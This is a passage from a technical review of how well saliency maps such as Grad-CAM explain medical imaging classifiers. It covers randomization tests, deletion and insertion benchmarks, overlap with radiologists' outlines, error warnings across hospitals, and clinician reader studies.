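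*Localization utility* is the overlap between the map and the marked disease, which is a form of plausibility. The researchers measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every marked pixel ranks above every unmarked one. For pneumothorax, the best method was XRAI, a relative of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of pixels. It reached 0.224, against 0.404 for a U-Net, a network trained to draw the outlines directly. The researchers also tested a single map of where the disease usually appears, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation images, and used it for every patient. This fixed map scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM was not statistically different from it. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465 and beat Grad-CAM and every other method except XRAI, which scored 0.519.

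The Grad-CAM maps could be faithful despite their low overlap with the outlined area. As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier may rely on a chest drain, much of which lies outside that area.

*Sensitivity to weight randomization* used the cascading procedure on Inception v3 and measured the similarity between maps with SSIM. A method passed if its maps from the original and fully randomized networks were less similar than the maps of two different patients were on average. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two failed on the pneumonia images. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both.

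The *repeatability* test compared the maps of two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights. The *reproducibility* test compared the maps of an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121. The lower threshold for both was an SSIM of 0.5. Grad-CAM scored above it on the pneumonia images but below it on the pneumothorax images. XRAI had the highest repeatability, 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, while the outlines drawn by two separately trained U-Nets had an SSIM of 0.976.

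Low scores on these last two criteria are hard to interpret because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features, for example one on the drain and the other on the lung edge. Faithful maps of those networks should differ. Arun and colleagues concede that explanations need not agree across models. Their finding that all eight methods failed at least one criterion is therefore only partly evidence about faithfulness.

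Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, applied the same four criteria to six methods, using a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand. Three radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities in 638 test images. Again no method met all four criteria. This time Grad-CAM passed the repeatability and reproducibility tests but failed the weight randomization test.

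The table compares the results of the weight test in the three studies. The photographs are those of Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | Photographs | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays | Arm and hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Vanilla gradient | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | fail | fail | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | pass | pass | not tested |
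| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | not tested |
| XRAI | not tested | fail | fail | fail |

Only XRAI had the same result wherever researchers tested it. The threshold for passing may explain part of the reversal for guided backpropagation. Chest X-rays of different patients look much alike, so their maps probably do too, and a randomized map can then fall below the threshold fairly easily. Adebayo and colleagues used no such threshold. A pass applies only to the combination of network, images and similarity measure that was tested, so someone who uses Grad-CAM on a new classifier can't rely on a pass from an older study.

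### What a pass rules out

A method that is supposed to reveal what a model has learned must pass the test. But passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and that dependence could be entirely wrong. For example, reversing the sign of every value in the maps would make the most important regions appear the least important. It would not change the rank correlation between two maps, so the reversed method would get the same test result.

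The VGG16 network with disconnected rows is a less artificial case. Its Grad-CAM maps depended on the network's weights, yet they highlighted objects that could not affect the output.

A saliency map can also stay the same when a change to the image makes the model's predictions worse, and the weight test does not check for this. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts who tried to pick out the altered ones were right less than 44.8% of the time. In a commercial prototype, such changes lowered the AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, so a doctor could not have told from the map that the model was making more mistakes.

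### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests a map's ranking of regions against the model's actual behavior:

1. Divide the image into pixels or patches and rank them by the map, most important first.
2. Record the model's confidence in the diagnosis for the intact image.
3. Remove the highest-ranked patches, for instance 5% of the total, and record the confidence again.
4. Continue until nothing is left, plot confidence against the share removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

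If the map is faithful, confidence falls early in the deletion test and the area under the confidence curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

For example, suppose an image has ten patches and the classifier relies entirely on a chest drain in one of them. Its confidence is 0.9 with the drain and 0.1 without it. A map's deletion score is 0.14 if it ranks the drain's patch first and 0.86 if it ranks that patch last. Random rankings average 0.50. The best achievable score depends on the model and the image, so a map's score has to be compared with the scores of other rankings on the same model.

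Deletion and insertion tests can legitimately disagree. For example, a classifier might give a high score if it finds either the drain or the lung edge. Its confidence would rise as soon as one of them is inserted, but fall only once both are deleted. A map that highlights only the drain would therefore do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 saliency methods on ImageNet and on ten of the medical datasets in MedMNIST, a collection of small standardized images. Grad-CAM's rank depended heavily on the score and the dataset. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) but the worst deletion score (0.165). On breast ultrasound images, it had the best deletion score (0.411) but the worst insertion score (0.474).

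The ultrasound scores also show a problem with the test. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, four other methods scored above 0.85 on insertion and above 0.91 on deletion. The network's confidence must have been high whether most of the image was missing or present. It apparently produced the same diagnosis even for a nearly blank image, and if so, the curves are of little use for judging the maps.

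### What to put in place of a deleted patch

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so experimenters usually fill deleted patches with a fixed value such as black. This leaves sharp-edged squares where there should be tissue, making the image unlike any the model saw in training. If confidence then drops, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the squares may have disrupted its calculation. The fill can also add false evidence, since a classifier might classify a black patch over the lung as the air of a pneumothorax.

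One response is to retrain the model, as in the ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images and train a new network on what remains. Because this network has seen blanked areas during training, a drop in its accuracy should mean that useful information is gone. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several saliency methods did about as badly as random rankings on this benchmark.

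But retraining produces a different model, and faithfulness concerns the original one. Suppose the original model relied on chest drains and its maps correctly highlighted them. If the drains were deleted from the images, a new network trained on them could learn to use the lung edge and perform just as well, so the faithful maps would appear to have marked nothing important.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original model and fills in deleted pixels with less artificial values. It estimates each value from neighboring pixels and adds a little noise so that the patch blends in. This reduces the disruption but works less well for large areas, where few real neighbors remain.

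Vision transformers allow another solution, attention masking. The experimenter excludes the deleted patches from self-attention, so that no other patch and no classification token can draw on them, and no replacement pixel values are needed. Most transformers are trained on complete images, so the masked input still differs somewhat from their training data. The technique is not available for convolutional networks.

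### How the filling changed the result for breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples labeled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. They tested seven saliency methods and four ways of removing patches, in steps of 5%.

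The "black" and "white" fills were set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of every test image. A third fill used the lowest intensity in each image, and the fourth option was attention masking. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine a transformer's attention values with gradients.

| Ranking by | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
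|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the difference was 0.176. Grad-CAM would therefore have seemed almost worthless for this model if tested only with black filling, but clearly informative if tested only with attention masking.

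Grad-CAM's score stayed between 0.323 and 0.347 throughout, but the score for random order changed much more. It was 0.355 with one of the two dark fills and 0.476 with the other, though the two might look similar to a person. Extreme black patches reduced the model's confidence wherever they were, so deleting unimportant patches reduced it nearly as much as deleting important ones.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed fills make saliency methods look similar to random order. Their numbers support this for black filling, but with white filling, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were still clearly better than random. The researchers prefer attention masking partly because it separated the methods more, although a wider separation does not by itself prove that the resulting order is correct.

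Grad-CAM again scored highest in the insertion test with attention masking, at 0.637. Gradient attention rollout scored 0.621, HiResCAM 0.583 and random order 0.505. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of deletions, gradient attention rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making its maps for the specific class being tested. A map for "malignant" can rank evidence for malignancy first and evidence against it last, so deleting regions in that order makes confidence fall quickly. Plain attention maps ignore the class and cannot do this. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score (lower is better) then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the methods compared and close to the 0.512 for random order. The last layer's attention scored 0.407.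 For this model, Grad-CAM was good at showing which regions favored one diagnosis over another, but poor at finding the regions that mattered in general.

The maps' appearance was a poor indicator of these results. In the malignant case the researchers show, every class-specific method highlighted the region of the lesion, and Grad-CAM's highlight was the most diffuse. Grad-CAM still scored better than most of the others.

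The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 57% and an AUROC of 0.81 for malignant cases. A stronger model might rely on smaller or more specific features, and Poolpol and colleagues say their ranking of methods may not hold for such a model.

### Comparing maps with blobs and noise

Random order may also be too weak a baseline. A Grad-CAM map is a smooth patch, and in many medical images the organ of interest is in the middle. Deleting a large, connected area near the center could reduce a model's confidence even if the map contained no information about the model. To test for this, experimenters need null maps, which share the shape or smoothness of the real maps but are made without the model.

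Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026) ran such a comparison in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, in CT scans of 42 children with the condition and 42 without it, matched by age and sex. Each network saw one of four regions of the heart, and together they reached an AUROC of 0.829. Each Grad-CAM map had only 4 by 4 cells, which the software enlarged 28-fold in each direction.

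The researchers compared the maps with two kinds of null map. One was a blob in the center, as wide as the real highlights typically were. The other was random noise on a 4 by 4 grid, enlarged in the same way as the real maps. They made eight comparisons with each kind, one for deletion and one for insertion for each of the four regions.

Grad-CAM did better than the centered blob in all eight comparisons, significantly so in seven. Against the matched noise, it did significantly better in two comparisons, significantly worse in two and not significantly differently in four. For the region around the hole between the heart's lower chambers, Grad-CAM did better than the noise on the deletion test but worse on the insertion test.

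If the researchers had used only the blob, they would have concluded that the maps contained information about what the networks relied on. The noise shows that this conclusion would have been premature. They made no claim about localization and presented the maps only as illustrations.

The same maps passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. With the network's final convolutional block randomized, the rank correlation with the original map was −0.024, about what unrelated maps would give. After training on shuffled labels, it was 0.208. The maps therefore depended on the weights and labels, but they did not reliably rank image regions better than noise.

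ResNet-18 also has the pooling head that makes Grad-CAM's arithmetic exact on the internal grid, but this was evidently not enough to rank parts of the image correctly. Each grid cell covered a quarter of the image's width and drew on pixels beyond that, so the map could not single out a structure as small as a hole in an infant's heart. The study was small, and it filled deleted cells with the average intensity of the slice, which has the drawbacks of any fixed fill. Grad-CAM had no consistent advantage over noise in this study, but a larger one might find a small advantage.

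Altering the scans directly was more informative. The researchers used a network that saw the whole heart, replaced one small cube of the scan at a time with the average intensity, and recorded how much the predicted probability fell. For three of the defect's four components, altering the places doctors had marked lowered the probability 1.8 to 4.1 times as much as altering other tissue at the same distance from the center. The difference was not significant for the fourth component.

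### The disagreement over transformers

Results for Grad-CAM in vision transformers are mixed, although its weak theoretical basis there gives reason to expect it to do badly. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) reports in its abstract that Grad-CAM's fidelity degrades significantly in a transformer trained on lung cancer CT scans. Poolpol and colleagues found Grad-CAM among the best methods for their transformer.

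The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Panboonyuen trained four convolutional networks and one vision transformer on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients. The paper defines three measures: overlap with the tumor, loss of confidence after masking the highlighted area, and agreement between repeated training runs. But it gives no values for any of them. Its only evidence is maps for ten images, and its description of those maps contradicts the abstract. According to the description, the transformer's maps pinpointed malignant areas, with occasional errors such as highlighting the background of a normal scan. The two ResNets' maps were diffuse, and the DenseNet's often highlighted the edges of the image.

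Even the description covers how plausible the maps look, not how faithful they are to the model. Panboonyuen suspects that the DenseNet had learned a shortcut from the image edges. If so, its odd-looking maps were faithful, while the transformer's neat ones may or may not have been. Checking this would require altering the regions the maps highlight. The study therefore has no measured result to explain by differences in task or model.

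Studies that did measure something disagree partly because they used different measures. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) asked radiologists to rate maps from a transformer that detects pneumothorax. They called an attention-based map useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM in 39%. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the figures were 52% and 51%, so the gap came mostly from cases where the model was wrong. These ratings measure what radiologists found helpful, and a method that scores better on them could still score worse on deletion tests.

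Grad-CAM's performance also depends on the model. Kowsar and colleagues ranked each method by its average place on six measures across all their datasets. Grad-CAM came first of 11 on a standard vision transformer and second on CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text. It came fourth on the convolutional ResNet-50, even though its arithmetic is best justified there. Its ranking also varied with the type of image. On the ResNet-50, its average place was 2.67 for ImageNet photographs but 7.78 for CT images.

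These rankings need some caution. They combine measures of faithfulness with a measure of a separate property, how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Two of the six measures have identical values in all the supplement's results for ImageNet and the medical datasets, so the average counts one of them twice. On some datasets, every method also scored the same on those two measures, because the network put all the images in one class. Grad-CAM's average rank for the transformer on ImageNet also differs between the main paper (2.17) and the supplement (3.33).

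Grad-CAM can also differ between transformer studies, because the user has to choose which layer's patches to weight. Chapagai and colleagues judged it a poor explainer for their transformer, but they might have got a different result from another layer of the same model.

The measured results so far do not show that Grad-CAM generally does worse than other methods on transformers. They are weaker evidence that its maps are faithful, because the best of several methods can still be poor. Neither Poolpol and colleagues nor Kowsar and colleagues report comparing the Grad-CAM maps with equally smooth noise, which the cardiac CT maps did not consistently outperform.

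## Do saliency maps mark the disease, and can they warn that a diagnosis is wrong?

A doctor who sees a heatmap beside a diagnosis has no time to delete parts of the image and rerun the model, so the natural check is whether the highlighted area is where the disease should be. This works only if the maps usually highlight the disease when the diagnosis is right and look noticeably different when it is wrong.

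### How closely the maps match radiologists' markings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including lung lesions, enlarged hearts and medical devices, on a CheXpert test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored the saliency maps and the second group's annotations against the first group's outlines.

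One score was intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and a map highlights 400 pixels that include the whole lesion, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. The other score, the hit rate, is more lenient. It is the share of findings for which the map's brightest pixel, or the radiologist's chosen point, falls inside the reference outline.

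The study's design somewhat favored the maps. The main comparison included only X-rays on which the model had detected the finding. The researchers also averaged the maps from several saved versions of each network, and these averages overlapped with the outlines more than the best single version's maps did.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. Its IoU was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but its hit rate was not significantly better for any finding.

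Radiologists often disagreed about where a finding ended. Their average IoU was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.720. A low IoU can therefore reflect an unclear boundary as well as a poor map, so Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting the hit rate too.

Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. The researchers attribute this partly to its coarse maps. They describe a grid of 14 by 14 cells for an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels across, larger than many lesions. When an X-ray showed the same finding in several places, the map often merged them into one large patch. The number of places had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's hit rate, but the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists widened as the number rose.

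The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, and Harvard Medical School concluded in its account that heatmaps needed further refinement.

### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

Poor overlap can have two causes. The model may rely on something other than the disease, in which case a faithful map should miss the disease. Or the model may rely on the disease while the map misrepresents it. Saporta and colleagues call the second case "our nightmare scenario" because a hospital might reject a sound model based on a bad map. Both faults can also occur together, so a low overlap score alone doesn't show which is present.

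The overlap scores for medical devices, such as pacemakers and chest tubes, make it hard to tell whether the model or the map is at fault. The model detected devices with an AUROC of 0.969, one of its best results, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 35.7% of the time, and the average IoU was 0.163. This could mean that the model recognized these patients partly by other signs, such as the position in which technicians X-ray people who are too ill to stand. It could also mean that the model detected the devices themselves, but the map was too coarse to follow a thin tube.

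High overlap is also ambiguous, especially when a finding is always in the same place. In the hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues, the peak of the DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (thickening of the membrane around the lungs) in the Vietnamese collection. The heart is large and near the center of the image, so even a map with little information about the model would often hit it. Arun and colleagues' fixed map of typical disease locations, which matched or beat Grad-CAM, raises the same concern.

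Overlap could still be useful as a warning if it fell when the model was unsure or wrong. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's IoU rose with the model's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest maps may be safer to use when the model confidently makes a positive prediction.

Part of this correlation may come from the scoring procedure. In the full-dataset analysis, the software replaced the map with a blank one when the predicted probability was low. If the patient had the disease, a blank map had an IoU of zero, so low confidence and low overlap would go together however good the original map was. Calculating IoU also requires a radiologist's outline, which does not exist for a new patient, so a practical warning system needs a score computed from the image and the map alone.

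### A test at three hospital sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested such a score in November 2026. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then applied both to images from new NIH patients, Stanford patients and patients at two Hanoi hospitals (from VinDr-CXR). The test set had 25,554 radiographs and covered up to 12 findings. Each pairing of a radiograph with a finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

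At the new hospitals, the models made errors that a warning system would need to catch. They still ranked patients fairly well, but the probability thresholds that the researchers had tuned at the NIH often no longer worked. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at the NIH, even though its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83. Between 47% and 66% of positive results were false, depending on the model and the site.

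The maps again located disease less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, the hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet-121, 0.381 for the transformer and 0.888 for radiologists. The DenseNet-121's hit rate rose from 0.541 on all 827 outlined findings at Stanford to 0.687 on those it had correctly detected. The transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151, so its maps were less likely to hit the disease when the model had detected it than when the model had missed it.

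### Anatomical enrichment

The researchers summarized each map by its *anatomical enrichment*, which measures how strongly the map concentrates on the chest. Software outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph and drew a slightly larger region around them. Enrichment is

*E* = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

For example, if the chest covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the map's total value, the enrichment *E* is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If a tightly cropped image is 80% chest, an even map puts 80% of its value there, but *E* is still 0.8/0.8 = 1.

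The score needs no radiologist, so a hospital could compute it for every patient, but it is a coarse measure of plausibility. A map that highlights the healthy lung can have the same enrichment as one that highlights the diseased lung. Enrichment can show when a map highlights a marker in the corner of the image, but it can't distinguish a chest drain from a lung edge, because the drain lies largely inside the region.

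To test whether enrichment could identify errors, the researchers took all the findings that a model had flagged as present and measured how well enrichment separated the correct flags from the false ones. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false one. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence margin, which is how far its output lies above the threshold for flagging the finding.

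| Site | DenseNet-121, margin | DenseNet-121, enrichment | Transformer, margin | Transformer, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The margin predicted errors only modestly well, but better than enrichment in every case. Enrichment was at or close to chance except for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The DenseNet-121's maps concentrated on the chest whether the model was right or wrong. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of flags fell below 1.

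Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment, a weak score on its own, could improve a detector that combined two signs of confidence, the margin and how much the output changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted one version with enrichment and one without on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both to the other half and to the new hospitals. Adding enrichment changed the AUROC by between −0.0233 and +0.0048, and the confidence intervals excluded a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

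In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the largest confidence margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment slightly raised the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Enrichment was more informative about missed findings. Among findings the DenseNet-121 had not flagged, those actually present tended to have more concentrated maps than those that were absent. The model had apparently detected some evidence, but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captured most of this, because a near miss has an output just below the threshold. When the researchers refitted the detector with labeled cases from Stanford, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. This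 was the clearest benefit of the maps in the study, but it required local labels. Enrichment added almost nothing to the detector fitted at the NIH.

### Why the relation changed between hospitals

The detector fitted at the NIH rated a flag from the DenseNet-121 as slightly less likely to be correct when enrichment was higher. In Hanoi, however, correct flags tended to have higher enrichment, so including enrichment shifted the detector's scores in the wrong direction and lowered its AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

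Chapagai and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the relation at the NIH was very weak. The confidence interval for enrichment alone ran from 0.468 to 0.502, which includes chance. The change was mainly from almost no relation to a moderate one. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change, so an error peculiar to Grad-CAM can't account for it. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the effects. The researchers computed SHAP with Expected Gradients.

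Much of it probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital. At the NIH, the DenseNet-121's maps had a median enrichment of 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for a hazy area in the lung. Suppose each hospital has 100 flags for each finding, and the maps for each finding look the same whether the flag is right or wrong. At one hospital, 30 of the heart flags and 50 of the infiltration flags are correct, and at the other, 50 and 30 are. The AUROC of enrichment would be about 0.40 at the first hospital and 0.60 at the second, even though a doctor at either one couldn't use a map to judge whether a particular heart or infiltration flag is right.

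The results for individual findings support this explanation. Within a finding, the DenseNet-121's enrichment had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the confidence margin did so in 14.

Differences in label quality may have contributed. The NIH labels were extracted automatically and contain errors, so some of the "false" flags there were probably correct, which would make any warning score look worse than it was. Radiologist panels labeled the images from the other two sites. But better labels alone can't explain the Hanoi result, because enrichment was also at chance for the DenseNet-121 at Stanford.

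The study tested only one summary of each map. Others, such as how much the maps from different explanation methods differ for the same image, might do better. Some findings were rare, with only 16 cases of pneumothorax at Stanford and 18 in Hanoi. The researchers did not ask radiologists to use the maps, so a person might notice something in them that enrichment does not measure.

### Wrong diagnoses with plausible maps

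A saliency map can look plausible and accurately show what the model relied on even when the diagnosis is a false positive. For example, a classifier may mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. The more closely the fold resembles that edge, the higher the classifier's score and the more convincing the map.

For the DenseNet-121, this connection is built into the calculation because the values in its class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A confident false positive therefore needs strong evidence somewhere on the map, and Chapagai and colleagues found that this evidence lay in the chest, as it did for true positives. The transformer's maps don't add up to its class score in this way, but they were no better at identifying false positives.

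A map can mark a real abnormality even when the diagnosis is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, made 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR. For cases in which a network had named the wrong disease, they compared the maps with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists had agreed. The maps placed 9.8% more of their total value on abnormal areas than the chance level the researchers calculated. A doctor who checked such a map would see a real abnormality highlighted and might accept the wrong diagnosis.

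The maps could also mark a disease that the network had missed. For one of the three networks, a transformer, this happened in 51.4% of missed findings, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. At best, the maps for correct predictions placed only 15.3% of their total value inside the boxes. The study used one dataset and, under its selection rule, made no maps for pneumothorax, consolidation or atelectasis. Its result for false positives nevertheless agrees with that of the three-site study, which used a different measure.

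Other studies suggest that saliency maps can warn of a wrong diagnosis. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* reports that Grad-CAM maps highlighted relevant areas when a bone tumor classifier was right and missed them when it was wrong. But it supports this with representative examples, which can't show how often the difference occurs. A reader who knows that a diagnosis was wrong may also be less willing to call the same highlighted area relevant.

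Another common design tests only heatmaps from correct classifications. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 such heatmaps and judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly. Heatmaps from incorrect classifications might have received the same ratings, in which case they would not help a doctor spot an error.

### Clinicians and biased models

Even a map that clearly shows a problem helps only if the doctor acts on it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each participant saw predictions from both a standard model and a deliberately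 biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations.

Without any AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is therefore not reliable evidence of protection, although a moderate benefit remains possible. Even a 7.2-point reduction would have offset only part of the harm.

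The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These implausible maps should have made a careful reader suspicious of the predictions, but they did not help the clinicians recover their accuracy. The maps were therefore not useful as a warning, even though they faithfully showed the model's bias.

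Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without accompanying numerical information. The experimenters designed the explanations by hand, so this result concerns how people respond to heatmaps in general, not the quality of a particular method. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at the saliency explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe.

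### Do heatmaps improve diagnosis at all?

A heatmap might still help when the model is right, for instance by pointing a doctor to a lesion that is easy to miss. To test this, researchers need to compare doctors who see predictions and heatmaps with doctors who see only the predictions. If the comparison group works without AI, the predictions could account for the whole improvement.

In one study covered by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and when the explanations led the surgeons to change an answer, the new answer was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 16 orthopedists also did no better when they saw colored saliency maps with the predictions.

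In one study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer cases were less accurate when the AI display added maps of the tumor's location, and then further detail, than when they saw the simplest display. In an emergency department, 45 physicians diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays did not change their diagnoses when given predictions and Grad-CAM maps. That study shows little about heatmaps specifically, because the physicians apparently did not act on the predictions either.

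The review's overall count is more favorable than these results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions as positive, combining heatmaps with other kinds of explanation. The 23 include the neurosurgeon study for its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though nearly all of that rise came from the predictions. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only 8 of all 51 in the review as having a low risk of bias.

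Clinicians' opinions were more favorable than their performance. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Clinicians in a survey of 97 rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability. These ratings may be misleading, because ophthalmologists in a study of 27 often overestimated how well they understood AI explanations. A heatmap that raises trust without improving accuracy may also make doctors more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

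Some reader studies did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed skin lesions with AI predictions, both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. This is better evidence that explanations help than a comparison with unaided doctors would be, because the dermatologists had the AI predictions in both conditions. However, accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

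*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger gain with Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already examined every image once before they saw the heatmaps, and familiarity alone could have made them faster and more accurate. Showing half of the images with heatmaps first would have made the design stronger.

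The maps in that study also overlapped unusually well with the tumors, with an average IoU of 0.72, so they may have worked as pointers to lesions. A map that points to lesions well can still be useless for warning that the model is wrong, because it looks the same whether the lesion it marks is real or false.

Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives may help them catch errors better than heatmaps do. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer in line with the AI's reliability. Both studies were small, but these displays gave the clinicians a reason to doubt the prediction, which a single heatmap for the predicted disease does not.

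## Can saliency maps expose a shortcut that a model is known to use?

In the *JAMA* experiment, even maps that clearly showed a model's bias misled clinicians. For many models, it is unclear whether the map shows the shortcut. If a map doesn't highlight a chest drain, the classifier may not be using the drain, or the map may have failed to show that it does.

Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. They add a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, so that a network can learn the mark instead of the disease. They then add the mark to test images or erase it, and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the network relies on the mark, and a map that doesn't highlight the mark is unfaithful.

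### A marker in the corner

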